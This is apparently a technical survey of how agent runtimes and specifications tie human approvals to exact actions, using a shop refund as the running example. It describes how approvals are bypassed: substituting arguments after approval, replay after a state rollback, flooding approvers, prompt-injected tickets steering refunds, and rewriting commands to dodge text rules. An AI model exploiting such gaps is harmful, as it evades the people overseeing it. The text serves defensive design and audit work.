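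A user can pin a Claude Code plugin to a commit, an exact version of its code identified by a hash. Git, the version-control system that stores the code, also has branches, which are names that move to newer versions over time. If a branch's name matched the pinned hash, Claude Code could retrieve the newest code on that branch instead. Version 2.1.179 checks that the retrieved code's hash equals the pinned hash. This check has to happen after the download because the pinned name alone did not determine which code arrived.

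The other Claude Code flaw concerns hooks, which are commands that a folder's settings can make the product run automatically. Claude Code asks users whether they trust a folder before it runs that folder's hooks. OSV's *GHSA-q5hj-mxqh-vv77* (2026) reports that Claude Code determined trust from a file inside the folder without validating the file's contents, so trust in one folder could extend to the hooks of another. NVD's *CVE-2026-40068* (2026) lists versions 2.1.63 to 2.1.83 as affected. OSV rates the severity as high, although an attacker had to know or guess a folder that the user already trusted.

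### The fields an action record needs

These failures give a fairly concrete list of what the record for a shell command should contain:

- the program that will run, as well as the name the command uses for it
- every argument, in the form the operating system will receive
- the working directory, after following any links
- the environment variables
- the target machine
- the contents of any script or plugin that the command runs
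- the agent and the session that requested the command

A standing grant needs the same fields, except those the user has knowingly left open. If someone wants to allow a test command in any folder, the grant can record that choice explicitly. The OpenClaw grants were flawed because a missing field worked like an unlimited one.

Some of this information is in the tool call, but some exists only on the machine. Santos-Grueiro found that fourteen of the seventeen fixes check either a field of the request or whether the permission is current and broad enough, and would include such checks in every policy. The other three check a script's contents, the program a name resolves to, and the location a working directory resolves to. A developer can hash the entire call and still miss all three, so someone has to decide in advance to include them in the record.

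It is hard to decide how much an approval should cover. A snapshot of an approved script does not cover a second file that the script might load. But if an approval depends on every environment variable, a change to an irrelevant one invalidates it, and the user has to approve the same command again.

The advisories don't show how often approvals fail, because they describe flaws that somebody found, reported and fixed, and don't count the approvals that worked. OpenClaw's thirteen cases may partly reflect how closely people examined it, since the advisories about the working directory, the target machine and the environment all credit the same reporter. The collection is also incomplete. In July 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-2j8v-hwgc-x698* (2026) described shell commands for which OpenClaw approved one set of arguments and then built a different set to execute. Santos-Grueiro found further authorization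 problems during the research and reported them privately to the maintainers.

### An audit of ten agent runtimes

Developers who build their own agents often start with a runtime that can pause for approval. In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues reported an audit of ten such runtimes. They tested nine with a stand-in for the language model, so that a model's behavior could not affect the results, and reviewed the tenth, OpenClaw, by reading its code. CrewAI and AutoGen each offer two approval features, so the results have twelve rows.

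When a runtime pauses for approval, it typically saves the proposed call with the rest of the agent's state. Another program then sends the approval, and the agent resumes. The audit tested whether the call could change in the meantime. It did not count the approver's own edits to the arguments as substitutions, since they are a legitimate part of review. A runtime failed if a program could substitute another action using the documented resume function. It passed partially if substitution required write access to the stored state, and passed if neither method worked.

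Kodathala and colleagues could measure this in eight rows. Three passed, one passed partially and four failed.

| Runtime and version | Does the approved call stay fixed? | What happens after a rollback? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.23.1 | Yes | The call runs again |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 (code approval) | Yes | The runtime asks again |
| MCP Python SDK 2.3.0 | Yes | Not applicable |
| Google ADK 2.12.0 | Partly | The call runs again |
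| LangGraph 1.2.15 | No | The call runs again |
| Agno 3.1.3 | No | The call runs again |
| Pydantic AI 2.56.0 | No | The call runs again |
| CrewAI 1.15.27 (tool-call hook) | No, but low severity | The runtime asks again |

When code approval is used, AutoGen runs exactly the code the approver accepted. The MCP kit keeps the arguments on the server, so the program that returns the user's answer can't replace them. Google ADK rejected all five mismatched confirmations the researchers sent, but a program that could write to ADK's session store could still change the arguments.

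LangGraph and Agno execute a tool call with whatever arguments are in the saved state when the run resumes. Suppose a supervisor approves a refund of 12.00, and another program changes the saved amount to 1,200.00 before the run resumes. The approval contains only the word "approve", so the runtime has nothing to compare with the new amount. Pydantic AI takes its arguments from a message history that the calling program supplies. CrewAI can run several hooks on one call, and a later hook can change arguments that an earlier one approved.

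The OpenAI Agents SDK gives each call an identifier and ties it to one canonical version of the arguments. Santos-Grueiro, who examined the same release, describes a decision linked to the identifier and a fingerprint of the arguments. When a run resumes, the SDK looks up the decision for the call it is about to execute and rejects the run if the arguments differ. In the refund example, 1,200.00 does not match the approved arguments, so the payment doesn't go out.

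It is useful to compare both the identifier and the arguments. The changed refund could keep the old identifier and pass if only identifiers were compared, and one approval could apply to two separate calls for the same refund if only arguments were. The comparison does not cover facts outside the call, such as the order behind the refund. LangChain and OpenHands also do not reread approvals or outside facts when an approved call runs, a gap that Santos-Grueiro tests in separate experiments.

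The OpenAI SDK's row in the table is also one of five in which a single approval led to two executions after the researchers restored an earlier saved state. Runtimes save their state so that they can resume after a crash or retry from an earlier point. If the state was saved after the approval but before the refund, the approval appears unused when the state is restored. The identifier and arguments still match, so the runtime issues the refund again. The approval has no nonce or expiry of its own, and the rollback removes the runtime's record that it was used. The CrewAI and AutoGen features in the table avoid this by requesting approval for every call.

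The researchers also checked whether an agent could flood an approver with requests. They found no limit on pending approvals in any of the seven rows they could measure, and in five runtimes the model created 20 in a single turn. They concluded from the programming interfaces that none of the ten runtimes creates a signed approval record that an outsider could verify. The runtimes store approvals as unsigned flags in their saved state, so a company investigating a wrong refund could not use those flags alone to prove what the supervisor had approved.

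Later versions do not always fix these problems. Other researchers had reported substitution after approval in Agno releases up to 3.0.9. Kodathala and colleagues repeated the test on 3.0.9, 3.0.10 and 3.1.3, and all three executed the substituted arguments. Unlike the two earlier releases, version 3.1.3 did not execute the call twice when the same approval was sent again, but it still did so when an earlier state was restored.

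The audit covers the approval features that runtimes document, not what a careful developer can build with them. Failing the binding test matters most when an untrusted program can reach the resume function or the saved state. According to the paper, developers can close several gaps by storing each approval with a nonce and resuming runs only from a trusted service. A team that does this might use LangGraph safely even though it failed the test.

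The table also leaves out some of the most widely used coding agents. Kodathala and colleagues wrote manual tests for Claude Code, Cursor and OpenAI's Codex but did not run them. Santos-Grueiro read the documentation for Claude Code and Codex. Anthropic documents that Claude Code rechecks where a path leads when it opens a file. OpenAI's documentation doesn't specify what a one-time approval covers in Codex, so users can't tell from it whether a changed directory or a rewritten script would require a new approval.

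## Faramesh: a standard record of the proposed action

Several of the flaws in released products arose because two components described the same command differently, or because the description left something out. Faramesh, the checkpoint that Fatmi proposed in January 2026, turns every proposed action into one standard record before anyone decides whether to allow it. Policies, approvals, logs and the final check all refer to that record instead of the agent's wording.

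### From proposal to execution

Fatmi calls the record the Canonical Action Representation. It lists the actor on whose behalf the action runs, the target system, the operation, the resource, the parameters and the context. It also includes a classification of how far the impact could spread (the "blast radius"). For the shop's refund, the parameters would include the amount, the currency and the payee. The record excludes the agent's reasoning and explanations, which vary from run to run.

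A parser first extracts these fields from the proposal, which can be a structured tool call or plain text. Other code then fills in defaults, replaces alternative names with standard ones and puts the fields in a fixed order. Hashing the result gives the action digest.

The record then goes to a checkpoint that Fatmi calls the Action Authorization Boundary. Given a record A, a policy P and the current state S of the system, it computes

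B(A, P, S) ∈ {PERMIT, DEFER, DENY}.

"Permit" lets the action run and "deny" ends it. "Defer" suspends it until something changes, such as a supervisor's answer. That answer becomes part of S, and the checkpoint evaluates the same record again, so the answer doesn't release the refund directly. If a colleague refunded the order while the supervisor was deciding, and S includes that payment, the policy can still deny the refund. A crash, a timeout or a missing policy never leads to a permit.

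The same three inputs must always give the same decision. For each decision, Faramesh logs the action digest, the policy version, a digest of the state, the outcome, the time and a hash of the previous entry, which makes later tampering detectable. The shop could use this log to check whether last month's refunds would pass a stricter policy, without paying anyone again. But nobody can recover an amount from a digest, so the shop also has to keep the full records, policies and states. The log doesn't prove that a permitted refund went out.

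Before it acts, the enforcement point needs a signed permission that contains the digest of the action it has received. The permission can have an expiry time and a single-use limit, and an operator can revoke it before use. Fatmi says executors must reject any request without this permission, but the paper's implementation notes describe this check as an extra defense and rely on narrow credentials that the system issues only after permitting the action. For the shop, the check is essential unless the credential itself fixes the amount.

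### What Fatmi measured

Fatmi built a prototype and tested it on one developer's computer, with instrumented stand-ins for the tools. With 256 policies, the median decision took 2.24 milliseconds and 95% took no more than 9.61, which is negligible compared with the time a supervisor takes to reply.

None of the 10,000 direct calls made without a permission ran. All 10,000 attempts to use a permission for a different action also failed. A million duplicate requests for one action never caused it to run twice, and all 200 forced timeouts and shutdowns ended in a denial or deferral.

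The reported coverage is hard to reconcile with these results. Fatmi defines coverage as 1 minus the share of execution attempts that ran without a valid permission. If no attempt ran without one, coverage should be exactly 1, but the paper reports 0.9993 in normal operation and 0.9987 during bypass attempts. It attributes the gaps to malformed requests and test probes. The harness probably counted rejected attempts as if they had run, but the paper doesn't settle this.

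The consistency test also doesn't show that different actions get different digests. Fatmi reports that 10,000 equivalent requests all gave one digest, but a broken function that gave every action the same digest would pass too. The failed attempts to reuse a permission are better evidence that digests differ, although the paper doesn't say how similar the actions were, and telling apart two refunds that differ by one digit is a harder test than telling a refund from an email.

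Much of the remaining case for Faramesh is argued rather than tested. The paper discusses refunds, cloud administration, email and software deployment as scenarios but reports no trials of them. It describes a larger evaluation with 50,000 actions but gives no latency figures for it. It also reports that a stricter policy reversed some earlier decisions, without saying how many. The claim that agents cannot bypass Faramesh assumes that every action passes through its checkpoint (complete mediation), which depends on where a company installs it.

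### Canonicalizing a refund

Suppose the support agent proposes a refund and attaches a photo of the damaged item:

```json
{
  "tool": "issue_refund",
  "payee": "acct_7Qx",
  "amount": 12.00,
  "currency": "usd",
  "photo": "./photos/1042.jpg",
  "ticket": "HTTPS://Shop.Example:443/tickets/1042"
}
```

On another run, it might write the same refund like this:

```json
{
  "ticket": "https://shop.example/tickets/1042",
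  "photo": "/srv/support/photos/1042.jpg",
  "amount": 12,
  "payee": "acct_7Qx",
  "tool": "issue_refund"
}
```

Reordering the fields changes the hash but not the refund, so the software sorts them. The numbers 12.00 and 12 are equal but would hash differently, so they must be written the same way. Converting the amount to cents removes the decimal point, but the field must then name its unit. Otherwise, two components could interpret 1200 differently and still compute the same digest.

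The second proposal omits the currency because the tool uses US dollars by default. The record should still include "USD" so that an existing approval covers only dollars, even if the shop later changes the default to euros.

Each field needs its own rule for letter case. Currency codes can safely be converted to upper case, but `acct_7Qx` and `acct_7qx` might belong to different customers. Kodathala and colleagues built an approval gateway that converts email addresses to lower case and also has rules for paths and web addresses.

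The first photo path is relative to the agent's working directory, so the software makes it absolute. If the path goes through a symbolic link, the record should contain the link's destination. A program on another machine may not be able to find that destination, and the gateway follows links only when the action will run on the gateway's own machine.

The two ticket addresses are equivalent because case doesn't matter in the "https" prefix or the host name, and 443 is the standard port for https. The rest of the address can be case-sensitive. Kodathala and colleagues reduce an address to its scheme, host, port and path, which drops the query, the part after a question mark. They reject any address that contains login details. Their gateway executes the stored record, so it wouldn't send the query either. But if a system hashed the shortened address and then opened the original, `/refund?amount=12.00`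 and `/refund?amount=1200.00` would have the same digest.

Both proposals now give one record:

```json
{"amount_cents":1200,"currency":"USD","payee":"acct_7Qx","photo":"/srv/support/photos/1042.jpg","ticket":"https://shop.example/tickets/1042","tool":"issue_refund"}
```

The action digest is the SHA-256 hash of exactly this line.

If the refund tool is a command-line program, a shell (a program that interprets typed commands) can replace variables and wildcards in its arguments before it runs. The text `refund --cents $AMOUNT` stays the same when the variable's value changes, so the record should contain the final list of arguments, such as `["refund","--cents","1200"]`. The enforcement point should pass that list directly to the program without using another shell.

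Fatmi prints a digest for a simpler case, in which three proposals for an email lead to this record:

```json
{"tool":"email.send","to":"a@x.com","subj":"hi","body":"ok"}
```

The shortened digest is `6f3c8c1a...d2b9`. One of the proposals had a space after "ok" and an extra metadata field, and canonicalization removed both. The space hardly matters in an email, but when OpenClaw removed similar spaces from command arguments, two different programs ended up with the same approval text. Removing the extra field is safe only if the email tool never receives it. Kodathala and colleagues use a stricter gateway, which refuses any call containing an argument that isn't on the tool's fixed list.

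### What a standard JSON format settles

Developers can take some of these rules from *JSON Canonicalization Scheme (JCS)* (Rundgren, Jordan and Erdtman, 2020), which defines one way to write any permitted JSON object as a sequence of bytes. JCS, published as RFC 8785, is an independent, informational document rather than an official internet standard. Kodathala and colleagues compute their action digests by applying SHA-256 to JCS output.

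| Part of the record | What JCS requires | What each tool has to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Fields | Sorted names, with no spaces between elements | Defaults, and which fields the tool accepts |
| Numbers | JavaScript's standard spelling | Units, and which values to store as text |
| Text | The same characters, with one way to write special ones | Letter case, spaces, paths and web addresses |
| Lists | Items in their original order | Whether that order matters |

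JCS also prohibits objects that have two fields with the same name. If a refund had two "amount" fields, some programs would use the first and others the last.

Numbers need the most care. JCS uses double-precision floating point, a format that can't represent every large whole number exactly. For example, it stores 9007199254740993 as 9007199254740992. If these were two customers' account numbers, refunds to the two customers could have the same digest. Rundgren and colleagues require applications to write numbers as text if they don't fit this format, and expect developers to avoid floating point for money.

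Text can still cause mismatches. A program that reads the text "055" as a number may write it back as "55", and another may add ".000" to the seconds in a time. JCS accepts both versions but produces different bytes for each. Unicode can also represent "é" as one character or as an "e" followed by an accent, and JCS doesn't convert one form to the other, so a customer's name could look identical in two records that have different digests.

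The issuer and the enforcement point also have to use the same scheme. In Fatmi's printed email record, "tool" comes first, whereas JCS would put "body" first. Either order works, but if the two components used different orders, their digests would never match.

### Too coarse or too fine

Canonicalization can fail in two opposite ways. It is too coarse if two actions with different effects get the same record:

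C(a) = C(a′), although effect(a) ≠ effect(a′).

The rounded account numbers are an example. Permission for one action then works for the other.

It is too fine if a harmless difference changes the record:

C(a) ≠ C(a′), although effect(a) = effect(a′).

In that case, the enforcement point refuses an action that someone has approved. A refusal is usually less harmful than a wrong payment, so developers should keep a difference when they are unsure whether it matters. But frequent needless refusals give people a reason to click "allow always".

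Kodathala and colleagues found a harmless mismatch in Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which ties approvals to a digest of the action. The toolkit writes floating-point numbers in Python's style instead of following JCS, so it writes 12.0 where JCS writes 12. Three of the five sample values they tried would hash differently in a verifier written in another language. Microsoft documents this limitation.

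The check fails closed, so a mismatch blocks the action. A valid refund might not go out, but the mismatch doesn't let a different refund use the valid one's approval. Recording money as whole numbers of cents would avoid the problem for those amounts.

Fatmi requires Faramesh to give the same record to all proposals with equivalent effects, but this is hard to achieve in full, and the paper excludes "semantic accuracy" from its guarantees. In one of its examples, Faramesh treats "billing" and "svc_billing" as the same service because a table it trusts lists them as aliases. If a company uses those names for two different services, the table is wrong and one approval covers both. When arguments are themselves programs, such as scripts or database queries, no procedure can decide in every case whether two of them are equivalent.

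### CAVA: fingerprinting what a command means

*CAVA* (Wang, 2026) relies even more on interpretation. It converts shell commands, tool calls, browser clicks and other events into a description of what they do. The description includes the program, operation, risk category, affected systems, target, and whether the action is reversible. CAVA hashes selected fields to produce a fingerprint, and approvals refer to that fingerprint.

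Wang's main example is `git push origin main`, which publishes code from a branch called "main". Someone can also run this command inside `bash -c` or through `env`, a program that sets environment variables. Wang treats these as the same action even though the text differs, and argues that approvals shouldn't depend on raw text alone, because a rewritten command could evade a policy written for the original.

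This is a good argument against a rule that blocks particular text. If the shop blocks `git push origin main` and allows everything else, the rewritten command gets through. The argument is much weaker against act-bound authority, which permits only the approved action. The rewritten command has no permission, so the agent has to ask again, which is inconvenient but doesn't evade the approval.

Raw text is also insufficient because the same text can have different effects. `git push origin main` publishes whatever the branch contains when the command runs, so an approval given in the morning could release code that someone added in the afternoon. Adding the exact code version to the record fixes this. CAVA's reference fields include the branch but not a code version. Even the `env` example needs caution, since the variables it sets can change what the command does.

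The same gap affects refunds. In one of Wang's test cases, CAVA is expected to classify a refund through the payment company Stripe as a payment, which is enough to apply a rule that payments need approval. But the reference fields have no dedicated amount field. Refunds of 12.00 and 1,200.00 to the same account could share a fingerprint unless an adapter, the code that connects CAVA to a tool, adds the amount to a field that CAVA hashes. It would be safer to use CAVA's interpretation to decide which actions need approval, and to bind each approval to an exact record of the action.

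Wang tested CAVA on 96 scenarios, expanded into 384 variants. CAVA scored 1.000 on all nine measures, while a policy based on raw text scored zero on seven. Wang wrote the scenarios and calls the results regression evidence for a representative set, not a claim about all systems. Some of the scored tests are small. For example, the check that different actions get different fingerprints used eight pairs. Some of the zeros are also weak evidence against using raw text. A signed hash of the exact text would reveal a changed record too, so the baseline probably scored zero on detecting tampering because it kept no signed records.

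CAVA's users also have to trust whoever writes the parsers that turn commands into descriptions. Wang makes the record format and hashing code public but withholds the production parsers, which belong to a commercial product. An outsider can confirm that a fingerprint matches its description, but can't inspect the parser that produced the description. Wang lists dependence on one vendor's parser as a threat, along with parsers that miss dangerous actions and different actions that share a fingerprint. For an unfamiliar script, CAVA is supposed to report lower confidence or require a new parser, a sandbox run or human review.

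Faramesh's guarantees similarly assume that the canonicalization code is correct. To limit the damage from a mistake, the enforcement point can build the call from the approved record and discard the agent's original, as Kodathala and colleagues' gateway does. A field lost in canonicalization then can't affect what runs. This requires a record with enough detail to execute. A record with only the operation "refund" and an account, for example, lacks the amount to pay.

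## Two specifications: the Das Internet-Drafts and Microsoft's ADR 0030

Faramesh and CAVA focus on describing an action correctly. Two specifications from 2026 cover the later steps in more detail: issuing permission for the recorded action and checking that permission before the action runs. One is a set of Internet-Drafts by Sangam Das, an independent inventor in India. The other is ADR 0030, a design decision for Microsoft's open-source Agent Governance Toolkit.

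Three of the drafts matter here. The dispatch draft, which uses the 12.00 refund as an example, gives the checks in pseudocode. *tool_use Is Not invoke()* (Das, 2026) applies the checks to the tool-call formats of Anthropic, OpenAI and MCP. *Execution Finality for Agentic AI* (Das, 2026) sets out a stricter architecture.

Anyone can submit an Internet-Draft, and submission doesn't imply IETF endorsement. The drafts are works in progress that expire after at most six months. Version 01 of the dispatch draft, from August 2026, expires on 28 February 2027, and version 03 of the tool-format draft, from September 2026, expires on 9 March 2027. Both are intended for "informational" status, so neither would become a standard in its present form. Das has pending patent applications on related concepts, which a company should look into before building on the drafts.

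### A refund in Das's pseudocode

Suppose the support agent correctly proposes a refund of 12.00 to Customer A. The runtime turns the call into an action record, which Das calls a candidate act. With the shop's details filled in and some fields left out, it might look like this:

```json
{
  "candidate_act_id": "act-refund-1042-a",
  "act_type": "TOOL_CALL",
  "agent": {"agent_id": "support-agent", "runtime_id": "shop-runtime",
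            "delegation_depth": 0},
  "tool": {"tool_id": "shop-payments", "function_id": "refund.create"},
  "arguments_digest": {"algorithm": "SHA-256", "value": "(hash)",
                       "canonicalization": "JCS"},
  "destination": {"recipient_id": "acct_7Qx"},
  "consequence_class": "FINANCIAL",
  "instruction_provenance": {"source_type": "user"},
  "policy_state": {"policy_epoch": 42, "authority_epoch": 3,
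                   "revocation_epoch": 7},
  "freshness": {"nonce": "A81D4F42B779CC21"},
  "finality_sink": {"sink_id": "refund-desk", "sink_type": "TOOL_DISPATCH"}
}
```

The model chooses the tool and the arguments, but the runtime supplies the fields about risk and origin. The consequence class is the kind of harm the call could cause. The delegation depth is the number of times one agent has handed the task to another. The three epochs are version numbers that let the software detect a policy change or a withdrawn permission. The record contains a hash of the arguments instead of the amount, so a reviewer also needs the original call.

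The record then goes to a validator, which the draft calls the Protected Enforcement Domain. The validator denies the refund if the record is malformed, the nonce isn't new, or the policy has changed since the runtime built the record. It also denies the refund if the agent isn't allowed to use the tool, the delegation depth exceeds the limit, or the arguments go beyond the tool's schema. If the destination is unknown, or a high-risk call comes from an untrusted source, the validator either denies the call or escalates it.

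None of these checks compares the refund with the order. If the agent had proposed 1,200.00 from the start, and the schema set no maximum below that, the validator could have issued permission for it. To prevent this, the shop has to add a rule about order prices or ask a supervisor, whose decision Das treats as an input to validation.

If the refund passes, the validator signs a permission containing the digest of the whole record. The permission also names the tool, the destination, the policy versions and the one enforcement point that may accept it. In the draft's example, it lasts nine seconds. The enforcement point makes its own checks just before it calls the refund tool:

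| What changed after validation | What the enforcement point compares |
|---|---|
| The amount in the call | The hash of the arguments it received, with the arguments digest in the record |
| The amount in both the call and the record | The hash of the record, with the digest in the permission |
| The tool in the record | The hash of the record again, and then the tool names |
| The enforcement point | Its own identifier, with the one in the permission |
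| Nothing, but someone uses the permission again | The permission, with its store of used permissions |
| Nothing, but ten seconds have passed | The time, with the expiry time |
| The policy, or the list of withdrawn permissions | The current version numbers, with those in the permission |

The permission is valid for only one exact record, which specifies the exact arguments of the call. If 12.00 is changed to 1,200.00 in the call alone, the call no longer matches the record. If the record is changed too, it no longer matches the permission. The refund tool must not run if any check fails, so software that logs the failure but still issues the refund does not conform to the draft.

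Each permission can be used only once, but if the agent proposes the 12.00 refund again, the runtime creates a new record with a new nonce, and the validator can issue a second permission. Preventing this requires a rule that checks the order, such as refusing a refund the shop has already paid.

The pseudocode recomputes the arguments digest from the live call but takes the tool and the destination from the record, so the destinations still match even if the payment server's name resolves to a different machine after validation.

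The architecture draft closes this gap by requiring the enforcement point to derive the tool, arguments, recipient and destination from the operation that is about to run. It also splits validation between two isolated components. One records the source, purpose and permitted scope of information as it arrives, and the other validates the proposed action. Cryptography ties each component's evidence to the other's, so an attacker who controls only one of them can't authorize a refund. This requires a second isolated system with its own keys. The dispatch draft lets one protected service do both the validation and the final check.

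### Three tool-call formats, one record

The same refund looks different depending on which company's format the agent uses. The tool-format draft maps three common formats to one record:

| Part of the record | Anthropic | OpenAI | MCP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | `name` | `function.name` | `params.name`, with the server's address |
| Arguments | `input`, a structured object | `function.arguments`, a string of JSON | `params.arguments`, a structured object |
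| Identifier | Includes the call's `id` | Includes the call's `id` | Doesn't rely on the request's `id`, which can repeat across servers |

OpenAI's format delivers the arguments as text, so the software must parse them into fields before canonicalizing and hashing them. Otherwise, the same refund written two ways could lead to two valid permissions. For MCP calls, the record must include the server's address because two servers can offer a tool with the same name. The address prevents permission for the shop's payment server from working at another server.

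For MCP, Das puts the check in the client, the part of the agent's software that sends requests to tool servers. One check then covers every server the agent reaches through that client, and the servers don't need to change.

A model can propose several calls in one response, and each needs its own permission. Permission to search the help pages doesn't cover a refund proposed in the same response. If the response arrives in pieces, the software has to wait for the complete call, because an amount that begins with "12" could turn out to be 1200.

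Agents that operate a web browser are harder to cover because they propose clicks. When a click submits a form, the digest must cover the values in the form. If the model describes the click as a refund of 12.00 but the form contains 1,200.00, the record is for 1,200.00. If the software can't read the form, it must escalate or refuse. It must also refuse if the page has moved to a different web origin since validation.

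The drafts don't yet agree on the record's format. The pseudocode leaves out the user or service that started the task, which the schema requires, so a strict validator would reject the pseudocode's record as malformed. The tool-format draft adds an action type for computer use that the August schema doesn't list, yet both schemas have the same identifier. Developers may choose between JCS and an "implementation-defined" way of canonicalizing arguments, so two conforming products could compute different digests for the same refund. These mismatches would mostly block valid actions, but they would make it hard for two companies' products to work together.

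### The reference code and its measurements

Das has published a small Python implementation of the tool-format draft. It authenticates permissions with HMAC, which uses a secret key shared by the issuer and the verifier, and stores used permissions in a local database. A program that presents a permission must also prove that it holds a particular key, so a copied permission is useless without that key.

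The code passed all ten of its tests. It rejected changed arguments, a second use, a swapped MCP server, the wrong enforcement point, a changed web origin, an outdated policy version and an email prompted by injected text. The stand-in tool never ran when the code rejected a call. However, the same person wrote the draft, the code and the tests. All the data were synthetic, and the tests used no real model, payment service or mail server.

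In 500 runs on one Linux system, validation, the final checks and a trivial stand-in tool together took a median of 65 microseconds, and about 99% of runs took less than 177 microseconds. Hashing and comparing records therefore takes very little time. The timings leave out network requests, human review and the conversion of each call into a record, any of which could take longer. The draft requires a signed receipt for every decision to allow or deny a call, but neither the listed parts of the code nor the timed steps include one.

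A shorter Python sketch in the same draft has a serious gap. It builds a record from the call it has just received and compares the call's arguments with that record, so the two always match. It then looks up the stored permission by its identifier, without comparing the permission's digest with the record. If the amount changed from 12.00 to 1,200.00 after the validator issued permission, and the call kept its identifier, the sketch would allow the larger refund.

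Das presents the sketch as an illustration, and the full reference code refused changed arguments in its tests. The August pseudocode already includes the check that the sketch lacks, which compares the record's hash with the digest in the permission. Anyone who starts from the sketch needs to add that comparison and the pseudocode's checks on the tool, destination and policy version.

### What the checks depend on

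The software needs an instruction's source to enforce a rule about untrusted instructions. The record has one source label for the whole call, but a refund can have several sources. For example, the supervisor may have decided the amount while the payee's account came from the customer's ticket. Labeling the call "user" hides the ticket's influence, while labeling it "retrieval" may cause the validator to stop a refund that the supervisor wanted.

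The label "user" is ambiguous too. In a live support chat, the user is the customer, who benefits from a larger refund, so a rule that trusts users would trust the wrong person. There is no "supervisor" label, so the shop would have to tell supervisors from customers through other fields, such as the identity of whoever started the task.

Labels can also change as information passes through an agent's memory. If the agent saves an instruction from a ticket as a note, a later session might treat the note as something the user said. Das therefore requires memory writes to go through the same checks as other actions. But the provenance field is optional. Under the dispatch draft, the validator "SHOULD" escalate or deny financial calls of unknown origin, and in IETF language "SHOULD" permits exceptions.

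The consequence class has a different weakness, because the pseudocode assigns it from the tool's name alone. That works for a refund tool, but a general tool that sends web requests can fetch a help page or move money through a payment company, and one class can't describe both. The draft's list of classes to escalate when the origin is unknown also omits communication, which covers email, even though an injected email is refused in one of the tool-format draft's examples. Das fairly calls a payout with the class "informational" an implementation failure, but this means somebody has to classify every tool correctly.

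The checks also don't cover a payment made by another route. The dispatch draft requires that direct web requests, browsers, command lines and other agents either apply the same checks or be unable to produce the same effect. Das suggests moving the enforcement point into a separate process that holds the payment key, so that the agent's own program can't use the key. Some model vendors run tools on their own servers. Unless the vendor provides a place to insert the check, such a tool remains an open route, and Das says companies should list it as one.

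The pseudocode has a block labeled "ATOMICALLY" that marks the permission as used and calls the tool, on the assumption that either both happen or neither does. A database can guarantee this for its own records, but not for a payment at another company. If the shop's server crashes between the two steps, Customer A may get nothing, and if the connection drops during the payment, the shop may not know whether the money was sent.

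The September draft acknowledges this limit and leaves the remedy to developers. It recommends a test that stops the server between marking the permission and calling the tool, but does not include that test among the ten cases listed for the reference code. *The Action Evidence Boundary for Consequential Agent Effects* (Schrock, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, identifies the same need for a safe rule on using up one-time authority and handling uncertain outcomes.

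### Microsoft's ADR 0030

In April, Microsoft (2026) presented the Agent Governance Toolkit as a collection of defenses for agents, including approval workflows with quorum logic, which require a set number of approvers to agree. An architecture decision record (ADR) is a short document that explains one design choice, its context and its consequences. ADR 0030 covers how an approval applies to an action. According to Kodathala and colleagues, Microsoft accepted it on 11 June 2026. In Microsoft's *Architecture Decision Records*, the project's index, "accepted" means that the decision has been put into practice.

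Under ADR 0030, the toolkit creates an action record called an action binding and hashes all of it, so the approval covers every recorded field. The specification calls for JCS, but the code writes some decimal numbers differently. At execution, the toolkit compares the action's digest with the one in the approval and uses up the approval. It also keeps a hash-chained log, as Faramesh does.

The protocol fails closed, so a mismatch blocks the refund. Microsoft had already decided that the same policy and inputs must always lead to the same decision, and that an error in evaluating a policy must block the action. ADR 0030 extends the second rule to approvals.

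An approval can have stages, some of which require a person. A language model can give advice, but its output can't complete a human stage. An advising model may read the same ticket as the agent, so injected text that led the agent to propose 1,200.00 could also lead the adviser to recommend it. Counting that recommendation as a person's approval would remove the one reviewer who might have other information.

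The rule can't make the supervisor think independently, and a supervisor who always follows the model's advice still completes the stage. The host (the application that uses the toolkit) also has to keep the agent from accessing the approval channel. If the agent can answer from the supervisor's account, its answer may look like a person's.

In October 2026, Kodathala and colleagues tested the toolkit's code on their own machines with the twelve attacks they had used on AP2. Six applied, and the toolkit fully blocked four of them. It refused an action that changed after approval and reported a digest mismatch. It didn't accept a model's advice in place of a person's decision. Adding a recipient changed the digest, and the toolkit also blocked a pair of amounts that cancel each other out. The researchers also confirmed that each approval worked only once. They called the toolkit the strongest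 third-party design they had tested.

The digest reveals a recipient that someone adds after the approval. If the extra recipient was in the proposal from the beginning, both the digest and the approval include it. The supervisor then has to notice it on the screen, which ADR 0030 leaves to the host.

Two attacks partly succeeded. One was the mismatch in decimal numbers, which can only block an action. The other was flooding, in which the researchers were able to open 50 pending requests at once because ADR 0030 doesn't claim to control their number and leaves limits to the host. Making approvals single-use doesn't help, since each request would get its own approval and one mistaken approval by a tired supervisor is enough. A host could limit how many requests each agent can have waiting.

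The other six attacks did not apply because they target features the design lacks, such as standing grants. The tests covered only the toolkit's approval code, so they don't show whether a shop's own screens, accounts and payment tools are safe.

### What each leaves open

Das's drafts give no procedure for getting a person's approval. When the pseudocode escalates a refund, it returns "escalate or deny" and ends, without specifying how the supervisor's answer comes back. ADR 0030 provides much of the missing procedure, including stages and a rule about who can complete them.

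The drafts can also take account of where an instruction came from and how many agents passed it on, and they apply to every route that leads to the same effect. Kodathala and colleagues don't describe ADR 0030 as doing any of this, although Microsoft has a separate decision on limiting the trust that delegated agents receive.

A shop could combine the two designs by using an ADR 0030 approval as the human input to Das's validator. It would need to get the approval before issuing the final permission, because a supervisor may take an hour to respond and the permission in Das's example lasts nine seconds. The two designs also hash different records, so the validator would have to confirm that both records describe the same refund. If it compared only the ticket number, the amount could change between the approval and the permission.

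Neither specification specifies what the supervisor reads. Das's record contains a hash instead of the amount the supervisor would need, and ADR 0030 leaves the display to the host. A system that followed both could still show the supervisor a refund of 12.00 and bind the permission exactly to a refund of 1,200.00.

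## Context-to-Execution Integrity: authority for each field and effect

Das's action record has one source label for the whole call. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes CXI, a July 2026 system that instead checks the authority behind each important field. CXI addresses correctly formed calls in which a recipient, a path or an "approved" flag came from text an attacker wrote.

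Santos-Grueiro calls this failure authority laundering. Text that should be only evidence ends up determining what a tool does. A schema check misses it because "approved" is a valid value for an approval field, whether it comes from a supervisor's decision or from a sentence in a ticket. In a test of 192 cases, output that only had to fit a schema led to unauthorized execution every time. CXI prevented it every time and still allowed the legitimate actions.

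### What a build log may decide

Suppose a coding agent maintains the shop's refund software. A continuous integration (CI) service, which builds and tests the code after each change, reports a failed test. The agent reads the CI log and proposes to edit a file. CXI treats the log as writable context, meaning anything an attacker could write or influence. It treats the user's objective, the policy, the list of tools and the recorded approvals as trusted state.

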